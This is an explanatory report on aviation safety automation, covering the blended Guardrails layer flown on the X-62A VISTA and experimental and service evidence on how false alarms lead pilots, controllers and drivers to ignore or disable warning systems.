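Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a layer that never switches abruptly from the pilot to the fallback. They flew it on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 on which the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School tries out experimental flight-control software. An earlier version had stopped a small drone short of a virtual wall from over 100 km/h. The layer, called Guardrails, repeats these steps throughout the flight:

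1. It reads the jet's roll, pitch, heading, position, altitude, roll rate and G-load.
2. It predicts the path the jet would take if it began the fallback now. The fallback is a level 180-degree turn, to the left or right, whichever is shorter.
3. It finds the smallest clearance from any limit along that path, and checks that the jet could complete the turn. Call the result h. If h is zero, the fallback would only just stay within the limits.
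4. It converts h into a blending factor, λ = e^(−βh), where β sets how quickly the correction grows. If h is zero or less, λ is 1.
5. It sends the jet a mixture of the two commands: (1 − λ) × the pilot's command + λ × the fallback's command.

For example, suppose β is 0.01 per foot and the pilot is pushing the nose down towards an altitude floor. He commands 0.5 G, while the fallback commands 1.5 G. The table compares the blend with a switch that uses the same prediction but acts only at the limit.

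| Clearance (h) | Blending factor (λ) | Blended command | Command with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 feet | 0.01 | 0.51 G | 0.5 G |
| 200 feet | 0.14 | 0.64 G | 0.5 G |
| 100 feet | 0.37 | 0.87 G | 0.5 G |
| 50 feet | 0.61 | 1.11 G | 0.5 G |
| 0 feet | 1 | 1.5 G | 1.5 G |

Both layers enforce the same safe set because both depend on the same fallback. The blend removes the sudden jump of 1 G but starts correcting hundreds of feet earlier. It also makes the last part of the safe set hard to use, because the blended command reaches 1 G, the load needed for level flight, at a clearance of about 70 feet. A pilot who kept pushing would level off there. Raising β to 0.05 per foot would let the pilot descend to about 14 feet, but the correction would then grow from 10% to 100% over the last 46 feet instead of the last 230.

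Counting activations doesn't work well for such a layer. λ gets very small far from the limits but never reaches zero, so the count depends on how large a correction the engineer chooses to call an activation.

### Fourteen attempts to break the limits

In September 2024, the team completed 14 test scenarios in five flights. The pilots deliberately tried to break the limits, which is a harder test than waiting for them to make mistakes.

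With G-load limited to between 0.2 and 4 G, a pilot pulled the stick hard enough to command far more. For this limit, the layer capped the command without any blending. The measured load still exceeded the limit by a fraction of a G because the jet's response was more complicated than the model's. The team counts all 14 scenarios as successes despite these overshoots, which a slightly lower cap would probably have prevented.

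In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet. The jet stayed between them, and λ never reached 1, so he always kept some control. When he steered away from a limit, λ quickly fell.

Next, a pilot flew straight at a geofence, an invisible boundary around the permitted area. The jet gradually banked until it was flying parallel to the boundary. For about 25 seconds the pilot tried to roll towards it, but λ was close to 1 and his commands had hardly any effect. When a pilot keeps steering towards a boundary, gradual correction can therefore take away nearly as much control as a switch does.

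The hardest scenarios combined the geofence, the altitude floor and the G-limit. In one of them, the jet banked to 75 degrees to stay inside the boundary. A level turn at that angle requires 3.9 G (1/cos 75°), which left the fallback little room under the 4-G limit. In another run, the pilot repeatedly tried to exceed the limits for ten minutes without crossing the geofence or the floor.

A layer that failed in one scenario out of ten would still pass 14 in a row 23% of the time, so the tests don't rule out a substantial failure rate. The limits were also artificial, with the floor more than three miles above sea level. Singletary and colleagues mention that the jet lost speed rapidly in some tests, a problem the layer's limits didn't cover. Their model didn't try to control airspeed, and they suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air).

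The team tuned the fallback using pilots' feedback on how it felt, but didn't publish comments or ratings from the test flights. The recordings show that the layer changed the commands smoothly, but not whether pilots liked it or would leave it on. Singletary also runs a company that develops this kind of safety software, so an independent pilot survey would be particularly useful.

### Switching compared with blending

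Blending didn't eliminate chatter, the rapid switching back and forth that can occur near a threshold. As the pilot kept pushing towards the altitude floor, the jet bounced gently up and down for nearly a minute. Each time it got closer to the floor, λ rose and the fallback pushed it away, then λ fell and the pilot's command brought it back. The team could have reduced the bouncing by giving the fallback more influence near the limit, but decided that keeping the pilot in partial control mattered more. A latched layer such as Auto GCAS avoids the bouncing but interrupts the pilot for longer.

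Guardrails also began correcting relatively far from the floor, which the team acknowledges was conservative. The team could reduce this conservatism by improving the fallback, which would enlarge the safe set, or by changing the blending formula, which would only redistribute the correction within the existing set.

The blend needs little more computing than a switch, since both simulate the fallback and find the smallest clearance. The filter that Hobbs and colleagues planned for the Have Leash test needs more, because every command it selects must satisfy a *barrier condition*:

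rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

The function α grows with h, so the aircraft may approach a limit quickly when far from it but only slowly when close. If h is the height above a floor and α(h) is 0.1h per second, the aircraft may descend at up to 100 feet per second when it is 1,000 feet above the floor, but at only 10 feet per second at 100 feet.

To apply this condition when h comes from a predicted path, the computer must calculate how a small change in each of the jet's variables would alter the path. The VISTA model has eight variables, so the computer must track 64 sensitivities along the path. Guardrails doesn't need these sensitivities, but it doesn't find the smallest safe correction. It scales both the roll and the pull by the same λ, so a pilot who only needs help with his altitude can also lose some control over his roll.

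All three designs need an accurate model and a working fallback, but their safety proofs differ. For a switch, engineers must show that the monitor checks often enough to start the fallback before the jet leaves the safe set. For the optimising filter, they must show that a command satisfying the barrier condition always exists within the aircraft's roll and pull limits, which is often difficult. The proof for the blend relies on λ being exactly 1 at the edge of the safe set. The jet can't leave without passing through the edge, where it flies the pure fallback and stays inside. This assumes that the correction changes continuously and that the model includes any delay before it takes effect. The G-load overshoots show that the model left something out, although the consequences were small.

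The VISTA team didn't fly a switching layer for comparison. To find out whether switching or blending intrudes less, researchers would need pilots to fly the same tasks with both layers, using the same fallback and limits, and preferably without knowing which layer was active. The researchers would need to report all four measures, because a switch would probably do better on timing and a blend would probably cause a smaller sudden change.

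### Corrections that pilots may not notice

A gradual correction that pilots don't notice could hide a fault. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the jet has 200 feet of clearance but a faulty altimeter makes the layer calculate only 100, which raises λ from 0.14 to 0.37. A pilot who is used to getting 0.64 G at that point may push harder without thinking about it, until he is commanding about 0.13 G to get the same response. If the layer then disengages or he switches it off, the jet will suddenly follow the 0.13 G command and nose down much more sharply than he expects.

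Displaying λ in the cockpit might prevent this, though it would add another distraction. Recording it, as the VISTA team did, would at least let engineers notice if corrections were growing from month to month. The VISTA pilots had little opportunity to adapt to the layer, because they flew only five test flights in under two weeks and knew their job was to test the limits. A pilot in routine service might fly with the layer for months and forget about it.

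The tests also don't show how pilots would treat the layer in combat. A 4-G limit is reasonable for a test, but an F-16 can turn at about 9 G, and a pilot trying to evade a missile would want to use its full capability. He would have good reason to switch the layer off even if it worked smoothly.

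## Laboratory and simulator experiments on false alarms

A good safety layer produces few false trips in flight tests, so researchers can learn little from those tests about how people react to false trips. In a laboratory, psychologists can produce as many false alarms as they like. Their experiments often show that frequent false alarms slow people down and take up their attention, but they seldom give participants a way to switch the alarm off.

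### The cry-wolf hypothesis

The *cry-wolf hypothesis* is that false alarms make people less likely to act on later alarms. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz tested it in a long series of experiments, collected in *Cry Wolf* (1984). Participants received three staged warnings of a shock and had about three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began, although they could have waited. Breznitz studied both fear and protective behaviour, and designed a later experiment to separate them. The distinction matters for pilots because rules may require them to obey a warning they no longer believe.

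Later researchers also divided responses to alarms into two parts. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define *compliance* as the tendency to act when an alarm sounds, and *reliance* as the tendency not to act while it stays silent. With an automatic safety layer, compliance means letting a recovery run instead of cancelling it, and reliance means flying without separately watching for the same danger, so switching the layer off ends both.

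Compliance should depend on the share of alarms that are justified, and reliance on the share of silent periods that are safe. In the illustrative fleet used earlier, only 9% of activations were justified, but of the sorties on which the layer stayed silent, only about one in 500,000 involved a real danger. A pilot in that fleet could doubt nearly every activation and still be right to treat silence as safe.

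### Thirty-two false alarms in forty minutes

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether false alarms damage only compliance. Thirty-two students followed a target with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. In half of the 80 30-second trials, the gauge left its permitted range and the student had to press a key.

One group of students worked without an aid, and the other three groups each had an aid that gave a spoken alert when it detected a fault. The first aid made no errors. The second aid's only errors were false alarms on 32 trials, and the third's were misses on 32 trials. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

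| Aid | Alarms that were true | Silent trials with no fault | Average response time | Detection (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

Going by the published test statistics, the false-alarm group did worse than the miss group by about 1.6 standard deviations in detection and 1.4 in speed. These effects are very large, but each group had only seven or eight students, so the true difference in speed could plausibly range from 0.3 to 2.5 standard deviations.

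The students with the false-alarm-prone aid still acted on 93% of true alarms, but took 1.69 seconds, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect aid, apparently because they checked the gauge first. The false alarms therefore harmed compliance mostly by slowing it. An extra 1.3 seconds would be serious in a cockpit, since it is nearly all of the nuisance budget the F-16 team measured. An automatic recovery avoids this delay because it doesn't wait for the pilot to check.

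False alarms also made the students rely less on the aid. This aid never missed a fault, so they could safely ignore the gauge until the aid sounded an alarm. Yet in the seconds before any alarm, their tracking error averaged 243 on the researchers' scale, compared with 98 in the group with no aid and 131 in the group with a perfect one. The miss group averaged 182, which was not significantly different from the false-alarm group. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, had already reported a similar effect using an eye tracker, with frequent false alarms leading people to look more at the gauges and less at their other tasks.

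Dixon's team suggest that false alarms are so noticeable, and often so annoying, that people conclude the aid is unreliable in general. But the students may also have had a sensible reason to look at the gauge before the alarm. The aid gave an alarm on 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds in, so an early glance could have helped them judge it. The researchers considered this explanation too, but noted that the students' decisions were slower rather than faster. A pilot who expects a handful of activations in a career does not have this reason to keep looking.

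The students with the false-alarm-prone aid did worse than those with no aid. They would have been right to switch it off, but the experiment didn't let them. The task also favoured doing without the aid, because students could detect faults about as well by reading the gauge themselves, whereas a disoriented or unconscious pilot can't do the monitor's job.

### Answering some alarms and not others

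People usually respond less often to an alarm that is frequently wrong, but they don't ignore it completely. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect*, gave 138 students alarms of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true, while they worked on another task. About 90% of the students answered alarms at roughly the rate at which they were true, which psychologists call *probability matching*. The rest followed an all-or-none strategy. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the other task changed response rates only modestly. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) reported the same pattern in a journal article, *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*.

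Matching is a poor strategy when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones, and answers 25% of them, will ignore three quarters of the real dangers that the alarm detects. If pilots in the illustrative fleet used matching, they would let only 9% of recoveries run and cancel about ten out of eleven correct ones, even though the consequences assumed there would justify letting every recovery run. Bliss didn't test alarms that were true less than 25% of the time, so the 9% figure is an extrapolation. It probably also overstates how often pilots would cancel recoveries, because cancelling one takes more effort than ignoring a warning.

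The 10% who used an all-or-none strategy may be more informative than the 90% who matched for predicting who will use an off switch. An average response rate can't distinguish between these strategies. A squadron in which every pilot answers half the alarms has the same average as one in which half the pilots answer every alarm and the other half have turned the alarm off, but the pilots who have turned it off get no protection from it.

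### When false alarms do less harm

In *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, participants did a simulated baggage-screening task alone or with an aid that was right 95% of the time. The results gave no evidence that the aid's false alarms hurt performance more than its misses did. Dixon's imperfect aids were wrong on 40% of trials, so false alarms may be the more harmful error only when they are very common. The tasks also differed in other ways, which could explain the different result instead.

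Neither aid behaved much like the illustrative layer, which activates very rarely and is seldom justified when it does. That combination is hard to reproduce in the laboratory, because most participants would finish an hour's session without hearing an alarm.

Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, avoided the problem by describing the error rates to their 207 participants instead of having them experience the errors. Participants stood to lose $20 if a randomly drawn ball was black, and could buy protection for $5 after seeing a signal about its colour. When the signal was always right, 82.5% bought protection after an alarm. When it gave false alarms but never missed a black ball, 80.9% did.

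False alarms therefore had almost no effect on compliance. This was reasonable, because the alarms were still right about half the time and protection was worth its price whenever the chance of a loss exceeded 25%. Reliance fell instead. The share of participants who bought protection after an all-clear rose from 4.9% to 28.0%, even though this signal's all-clears were always correct. Participants seem to have treated false alarms and misses as the same general kind of unreliability, much as Dixon's team had suggested.

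Ugarov's team also asked participants how much they would pay to receive the signal, which is the closest any of these laboratory experiments came to asking whether people would leave an alarm on. Suppose 10% of balls are black, and the signal warns of every black ball but also gives a false alarm on half of the other draws. Following the signal means buying protection 55% of the time, at an average cost of $2.75. Never buying protection costs only $2 on average, so the signal is worth nothing. When black balls were rare (10% or 20% of draws), participants overvalued signals with false alarms by about 60 cents on average.

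Participants did not undervalue these signals, as they should have if people simply wanted to be rid of alarms that are often false. But they hadn't experienced the false alarms, and they were used to thinking of signals as helpful. A commander who reads a false-trip rate in a briefing may likewise tolerate it more than the crew who experience the interruptions, but this is a guess, and the experiment didn't compare the two.

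### Disagreeing with a correct command

Pilots also depart from correct automatic commands. Pritchett and Hansman (1997), in *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, studied a system that warns pilots when an aircraft approaching a parallel runway swerves towards them. In an earlier experiment, pilots did not follow its commands on 40% of approaches, and the aircraft came too close more often in those cases. The pilots seemed to be using a simpler rule of their own, based on whether the other aircraft had entered a strip between the two approach paths.

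To test this, the researchers drew different danger boundaries on the traffic display. Twelve people each completed 36 runs. Three were flight instructors, six had some flying experience, three had none, and no one was an airline pilot. Without automatic alerts, participants tended to react according to whichever boundary they could see. When alerts came from the system's more complex logic, participants responded fastest if the display showed the same logic and slowest if it showed the simple strip, but this difference in response time was too variable to be statistically significant.

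Pritchett and Hansman conclude that pilots check a command against their own view of the situation, and that the check takes time even when they end up obeying. Among the reasons they list for checking are that a pilot may remember earlier false alarms or have information that the system lacks. In a survey they cite, pilots said that they sometimes ignored collision-avoidance commands, or turned them off, when they could see the other aircraft or had heard over the radio what its pilot intended to do.

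A lower false-alarm rate wouldn't help much with disagreements of this kind, but showing pilots what the system is about to do might. The chevrons in Auto GCAS do roughly that by counting down to the recovery. The approach has limits, because a simple boundary is easier to show on a display than a calculation that changes every second. Making the commands compulsory would also reduce disagreement, but Pritchett and Hansman point out that this gives up the advantage of having a pilot who sometimes knows better.

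### Whether distrust spreads

An aircraft may carry several safety layers, and one bad layer does more harm if it leads pilots to distrust the others. Psychologists call this spread of distrust the *pull-down effect*. *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013) reported the effect in a simulated aviation task, for both false alarms and misses.

Joseph Lyons, who also led one of the interview studies of Auto GCAS test pilots, and his team tested whether one unreliable drone lowers experienced fighter pilots' trust in the others, which is called the pull-down effect. They published the experiment as *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, and Dolan (2024) describes it in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. Thirteen pilots flew six scenarios in a cockpit simulator. In each one they monitored four drones for errors and chose one to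 strike a ground target. One drone was unreliable in four of the scenarios. It added to the pilots' workload, but their trust in the other three drones didn't fall significantly.

This is encouraging, but the sample was only 13 people. A simple before-and-after comparison of that size would reliably detect only an effect of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, so a moderate pull-down effect could easily have gone unnoticed. The pilots also had to find the misbehaving drone, which would have encouraged them to judge each drone separately. A pilot who hears a false warning during an attack has no such task. Lyons told Dolan that other researchers need to replicate the result.

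### Thirty airline pilots with an off switch

The most direct evidence comes from Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020), in *A View from the Cockpit*. They had 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 each fly three half-hour simulator flights, with a different cockpit system giving false indications on each flight. The pilots could switch systems off or reduce their settings as they would in an aircraft.

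The first of these systems, which warns of approaching terrain, gave a false "pull up" alarm shortly before landing. Twenty pilots broke off their first approach, and 10 landed anyway. On the second approach, one of the 20 broke off again, eight landed with the alarm sounding, and 11 switched the system off. The pilot who had broken off twice switched it off before his third approach, so 12 of the 30 pilots switched it off in total.

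The second system warns of other aircraft and commands a climb or descent to avoid them. Twenty-six pilots reduced or disabled it, after an average of 4.5 false commands. Fifteen left it on a setting that still reported traffic but no longer issued commands, and 11 eventually switched it off. Of the four who left it fully on, three thought the risk of reducing it was too high, and one didn't know the simulator allowed it.

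The third system guides aircraft down to the runway. Smith's team write that at least a third of the pilots switched off the affected system in every scenario, but for the landing guidance this means 11 pilots chose a different method of approach. Eight others kept using the half of the guidance they still trusted. The terrain and collision results are more relevant here, because a pilot who abandons a navigation aid for a working alternative hasn't given up a safety layer.

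These results support the link between false alarms and switching off, but they don't suggest that pilots switch systems off lightly. All but one pilot obeyed every collision-avoidance command for as long as the system issued them, as the rules require. Most put up with several commands before changing anything, whereas a test pilot had predicted that pilots would put up with only one from Auto GCAS. When the collision system had an intermediate setting, more pilots settled on that than on "off". Designers who offer only "on" and "off" may therefore lose protection that pilots would have been willing to keep.

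The pilots also had good reason to think the systems were faulty. Some said they see at most one collision-avoidance command a year in their normal work, and in the study they got four or five in half an hour. The study is therefore much better evidence of how pilots treat a monitor that has plainly failed than of how they treat one that works as designed and is occasionally wrong.

The pilots' decisions also depended on the danger. Most of those who switched off the terrain warning said they were sure of their position, and the land around the airport was fairly flat. Five of the pilots who ignored the alarm on the first approach mentioned the good weather. If pilots mainly switch off a terrain warning when they can see that the ground is no threat, coverage falls by much less than 40%. This wouldn't hold for low-level attacks, where the ground is a threat.

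Several features of the study could have made switching off more likely. The pilots knew that it concerned cyber attacks on aircraft systems, and all of them met the three false indications in the same order, so the earlier flights may have made them more suspicious on the later ones. The study had no comparison flights with fewer false alarms. The pilots also faced no real danger, although 27 of the 30 said they would have treated the terrain alarm the same way in a real aircraft, and all 30 said so about the collision warnings. On the other hand, breaking off a landing had no consequences in the simulator. A pilot under fire or short of fuel might not be able to choose the cautious first response that two thirds of them chose.

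Smith's team measured trust only during each scenario, so they couldn't tell whether the pilots would have switched the warnings back on for their next flight. That could matter more than how many pilots switched them off. In the illustrative fleet, leaving the layer off for 100 sorties after each false trip would raise the harm of the false trip nearly eightfold, compared with about 7% if it were off for one sortie.

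## Records from systems in everyday service

The airline pilots in Smith's simulator study received more false commands in half an hour than they would normally see in several years. Service records show how people behave when alerts come at their usual rate. These records are harder to interpret than experiments, because nobody assigned the false alerts at random and each record-keeper counts something different. Most of the systems in them give warnings but have no automatic fallback, so people can ignore them as well as switch them off.

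### Fifty-four warnings on British airliners

A terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) compares an aircraft's position with a terrain map and warns the crew to pull up if the ground is dangerously close. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Avoidance of Controlled Flight into Terrain (CFIT)* (2007) counts "hard" warnings, which demand an immediate response, in flight-recorder data from April 2005 to March 2006. The data covered 37% of flights by British operators. The authority found 54 hard warnings and judged 12 of them genuine.

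That leaves 42 unneeded warnings, or 3.5 for every genuine one. But the CAA put the ratio at about seven to one, and the trade press repeated that figure, for example in Flight International's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots*.

The CAA did not show how it calculated its ratio from the two sets of data, the recordings and the mandatory reports filed after safety incidents. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Runway Overrun or Excursion Task Force* (2011), a collection that also covers terrain accidents, gives 41 "pull up" warnings in the incident reports for the same twelve months. If the CAA treated all 41 as unneeded and added them to the 42 from the recordings, it would have had 83 unneeded warnings to 12 genuine ones, or 6.9 to one. But that sum counts a warning twice if it was in both sets. The incident reports alone would also give about seven to one if five of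 the 41 were genuine. The ratio of 3.5 to one is safer to use because it comes from a single set of recordings.

The CAA's estimate of 26 hard warnings per million flights may cover only genuine warnings. The 54 hard warnings came from 37% of flights, which implies about 145 a year across all flights. At 26 per million, that would take 5.6 million flights, several times as many as British airlines could plausibly have flown. Scaling up only the 12 genuine warnings gives 32 a year and 1.25 million flights, which is much more believable. If 26 is the rate of genuine warnings, the rate of all hard warnings was nearer 117 per million, and a pilot making 400 flights a year would get one about every 21 years.

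The CAA worried that frequent false warnings would slow crews' reactions, but in all 12 genuine cases the crew reacted well within the expected time. Twelve cases are too few to rule out a moderate problem, since crews who were late one time in five would have a 7% chance of reacting on time in all 12.

The count also depends on who decides that a warning was false. Flight Safety Foundation's *TAWS/EGPWS Misunderstandings* (2006), a letter to an aviation safety magazine, complained that companies analysing flight data were writing off warnings as faults without justification, and argued that pilots' bias against nuisance warnings was unfounded. If the complaint was right, even a ratio of 3.5 to one is too high.

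### Newer figures from the manufacturer

FlightGlobal interviewed Don Bateman, the creator of Honeywell's version of TAWS, the Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS), about the CAA's findings. About 95% of the world's airlines used EGPWS at the time. Bateman accepted the rate of 26 per million and said that Honeywell's own data suggested as many as 60.

The published figures differ in what they count:

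| Source | Period and flights | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Civil Aviation Authority, flight recorders | April 2005 to March 2006, 37% of British operators' flights | Hard warnings | 54, of which 12 genuine |
| UK Civil Aviation Authority, incident reports | The same twelve months, all British operators | "Pull up" warnings that somebody reported | 41 |
| FlightGlobal, citing Honeywell | 2005, 500,000 flights by large airliners | EGPWS warnings | Up to 60 per million departures |
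| Bateman | Published in 2008, airliners with current software and satellite positioning | Unwanted alerts | Fewer than 50 per million flights |
| IATA, citing Honeywell | 1997 to mid-2012, over 18 million flights | Causes of alerts from the terrain map | About 2% from descending too early or flying towards terrain |

Bateman (2008), in *Indispensable Upgrades*, reports less than one unwanted alert per 20,000 flights, or 50 per million. He presents this as a large improvement, although it is hardly lower than the 2005 figure of 60 per million. The comparison isn't fair, because "unwanted alerts" may include milder cautions as well as hard warnings.

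The most recent data are in *Performance assessment of pilot response to Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS)* (2019), from IATA, the international airlines' association. Honeywell supplied and analysed the data, and IATA did not check them independently. Runways missing from the database caused 44% of the alerts based on the terrain map. Together with other errors in maps, position and altitude, they caused about 85%. Another 12% occurred when pilots manoeuvred close to terrain they could see. These were nuisance activations but not false trips.

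Most of these errors can therefore be fixed without making the system less protective. Bateman describes an airliner that struck power lines about 1,200 metres short of a runway in 2006 without any warning. Its software was out of date and it had no direct satellite position. He writes that correcting both would have given the crew more than 30 seconds' notice. The same update reduces both false trips and missed detections. Many airlines had never updated their databases, even though the updates were free.

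Honeywell's data contain less about how crews respond. Its analysts timed only the alerts that pilots responded to, not those they ignored. Flight Safety Foundation reports that response times peaked at two seconds for several kinds of alert, and that many alerts may have occurred in clear daylight, when the procedures didn't require a standard escape manoeuvre. In 65% of terrain-map alerts, neither pilot had switched on the terrain display beforehand. The share for all flights may be lower, because a crew with the display on may steer away before an alert begins.

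### Routine low flying in Alaska

Small commercial aircraft in Alaska often fly by sight at 500 feet above the ground, under cloud and between mountains. According to Aviation Week's *The Need For Terrain Warning Systems*, pilots there complained that the terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) warned them continuously below 700 feet, where they spent much of their working day. They found this distracting and inhibited the alerts most of the time. An airline pilot might get a hard warning only once in a couple of decades.

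On 25 June 2015, a sightseeing floatplane operated by Promech Air flew into mountainous terrain near Ketchikan, killing the pilot and all eight passengers. The pilot had flown into worsening weather with the terrain alerts inhibited. In *Collision with Terrain* (2017), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the probable cause was the pilot's decision to continue flying by sight in cloud or poor visibility, and a company culture that tacitly endorsed flying in hazardous weather. Local operators were competing for cruise-ship passengers, and the NTSB addressed one recommendation to the cruise lines' association and nine to the Federal Aviation Administration.

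In one of those nine, A-17-35, the investigators asked the FAA to find ways of giving low-flying single-engine aircraft effective terrain warnings with fewer nuisance alerts. Pilots had adapted to a threshold meant for aircraft that fly higher, so the investigators treated the inhibited alerts as a problem of design as well as discipline.

In 2016 an aircraft from a second operator, Hageland Aviation, hit a mountain near Togiak. The company allowed its crews to fly as low as 500 feet, but an NTSB simulation based on an estimated flight path found that the warning system would have sounded continuously for most of the flight if its alerts had been active. The board concluded that the crew had probably inhibited the alerts for most or all of the flight.

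According to NTSB (2018) slides on the crash, Hageland gave its pilots no formal guidance on when to inhibit the alerts or restore them. Routinely inhibiting them also went against the manufacturer's guidance. Once a pilot pressed the switch, the alerts stayed off until he restored them, so he could fly unprotected for long periods without realising it.

The NTSB wanted the FAA to change the equipment standard so that alerts would not stay inhibited indefinitely. It reasoned, in a passage quoted by Flight Safety Foundation, that busy or interrupted pilots forget to restore a system, and that training reduces this risk without removing it. For example, a pilot might need the alerts off for 10 minutes of an hour-long flight, starting 10 minutes after takeoff. If he forgets to restore them half the time, he flies without them for an average of 30 minutes per flight. A 10-minute timer would reduce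 that to 10 minutes.

But a timer is little help to a pilot who spends the whole flight at 500 feet. He would have to press the switch six times an hour and might look for a more permanent way to silence the system. He needs a threshold that suits low flying. The light-aircraft recovery module described earlier seems more promising because its test crews reported few nuisance activations at 500 feet.

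In July 2018 another floatplane crashed near Ketchikan with its terrain alerts inhibited. Anchorage Daily News' *Terrain warning system in floatplane that crashed near Ketchikan was turned off* (2018) notes that the FAA didn't require pilots flying by sight to use the system. The FAA had referred recommendation A-17-35 to a joint safety committee, according to Informa Markets' *Technical improvements are being developed for low-altitude, low-visibility flight*. It also issued a notice warning operators about routine inhibition and asking them to review their training, according to Plane & Pilot's *FAA Says Don’t Mute TAWS Alerts*. The notice acknowledged that the alerts could be a nuisance below the threshold, and better training leaves that threshold unchanged.

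Aviation Week lists further Alaskan crashes in 2010, 2013 and 2015 as part of the same pattern. These cases show that pilots inhibited the alerts and sometimes died with them off, but not how much this raised the risk. If pilots inhibit the alerts on 90% of low flights, about 90% of crashes on such flights will happen with the alerts off even if the alerts make no difference. Measuring the effect would require knowing how often pilots inhibited the alerts on comparable flights that ended safely.

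### Compliance with collision-avoidance commands

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) commands a crew to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. In 1993 questionnaires cited by Pritchett and Hansman, pilots said they had intentionally not followed 24.7% of these commands.

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, measured compliance from radar instead of asking pilots. They work for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, and used twelve months of recordings from the busy airspace of western and central Europe. The recordings covered over nine million flight hours and contained 1,256 initial TCAS commands, about one every 7,000 hours. The researchers assessed the 1,176 that lasted at least eight seconds.

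They judged each response in two ways. Method A checks whether the aircraft has reached the commanded vertical speed. Method B also allows five seconds for the pilot to react and assumes a realistic rate of acceleration. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary of the study, gives these results:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correctly after 8 seconds | 38% | 55% |
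| Followed correctly after 12 seconds | 55% | 54% |
| Flown in the opposite direction after 8 seconds | 34% | 1% |
| Flown in the opposite direction after 12 seconds | 17% | 1% |

The 34% figure comes mostly from the method. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute when TCAS commands a climb at the same speed. The pilot reacts after five seconds and pulls up with the standard acceleration of a quarter of g. Three seconds later the aircraft is still descending at about 50 feet per minute. Method A would class this as a response in the opposite direction, although the pilot did what the designers expected.

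Even by Method B's measure, pilots flew only slightly more than half of the commands correctly. In many of the other cases, they responded weakly or late rather than refusing. Radar also updates only about every four seconds, which makes the timing imprecise. IATA believes airlines should apply Method B to their own flight recordings, which would be more precise.

The figures of 24.7% in 1993 and about 45% now measure different things, so they don't show that pilots have become less obedient. The older figure counts deliberate refusals that pilots remembered and admitted, while the newer one includes pilots who tried to comply and did it badly. The radar study didn't examine pilots' reasons, so it can't show how much of the non-compliance came from distrust. Some pilots may think the command unnecessary because they can see the other aircraft. Others may be out of practice, since a pilot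 who gets one command every 7,000 hours may go a decade without receiving one.

The same recordings give a rare count of flights without working TCAS. On an average day, the system was out of service on 122 flights, and about 50 aircraft had it in a mode that reports nearby traffic but gives no commands. Nine million hours a year is about 25,000 a day, so if each flight spent one or two hours in this airspace, the 122 flights were roughly 0.5% to 1% of the total. Most of these outages were probably equipment faults rather than deliberate choices. Most pilots in Smith's simulator reduced or disabled the system, but they had a much stronger reason to do so than pilots usually have in service.

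Aircraft that followed their commands passed each other with more vertical separation, according to Michalski and Drozdowski. However, FlightGlobal reports that EUROCONTROL admitted its study was "not well placed" to determine directly whether ignoring a command made flights less safe.

### Air traffic controllers who didn't cry wolf

Air traffic controllers also get alerts about aircraft on converging paths. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined 495 of these alerts from American control centres that handle cruising traffic. They found that 45% were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58% between centres.

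Controllers at the centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. However, the researchers found no evidence that the additional unanswered alerts were true ones or that controllers responded later, either of which would have supported the cry-wolf hypothesis. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

This is good evidence against a simple cry-wolf effect, and it comes from professionals handling real traffic. It also shows why a falling response rate can mislead. A controller who answers every true alert and no false ones would respond to only 42% of alerts at the worst centre and 72% at the best, with no difference in safety.

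Controllers could tell real alerts from false ones because they were already watching the traffic on their own screens. Dixon's students had to turn away from another task to check an alarm, and a pilot in cloud near a mountain can't check a warning by looking outside. The result therefore applies best to operators who can judge the danger independently, and less to those who can't and so need the monitor most. False alerts also made up at most 58% of the total at any centre, far below the 91% in the earlier illustrative fleet. The study compared centres rather than changing the alert rate at one, so differences in traffic or staffing could have hidden a modest effect.

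### Cars, machine guards and coding agents

Car buyers can switch off many safety features, and some annoy them much more than others. In 2016, researchers from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety checked the settings of cars brought to dealerships for servicing. *Crash Avoidance and Driver Assistance Technologies – Are They Used?* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2018) reports that front crash prevention was on in 93% of the vehicles that had it, but lane-keeping and lane-departure systems were on in only 51%.

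The difference fits the nuisance explanation. A lane system reacts whenever a driver crosses a line without signalling, which attentive drivers do often and usually safely. Front crash prevention acts less often, and the danger is more obvious when it does. Default settings may also contribute. In some cars the front system comes back on whenever the engine starts, while a lane system stays off once turned off. A dealership check records the setting on one day, so it can't show whether the driver never turned the feature off or the car turned it back on.

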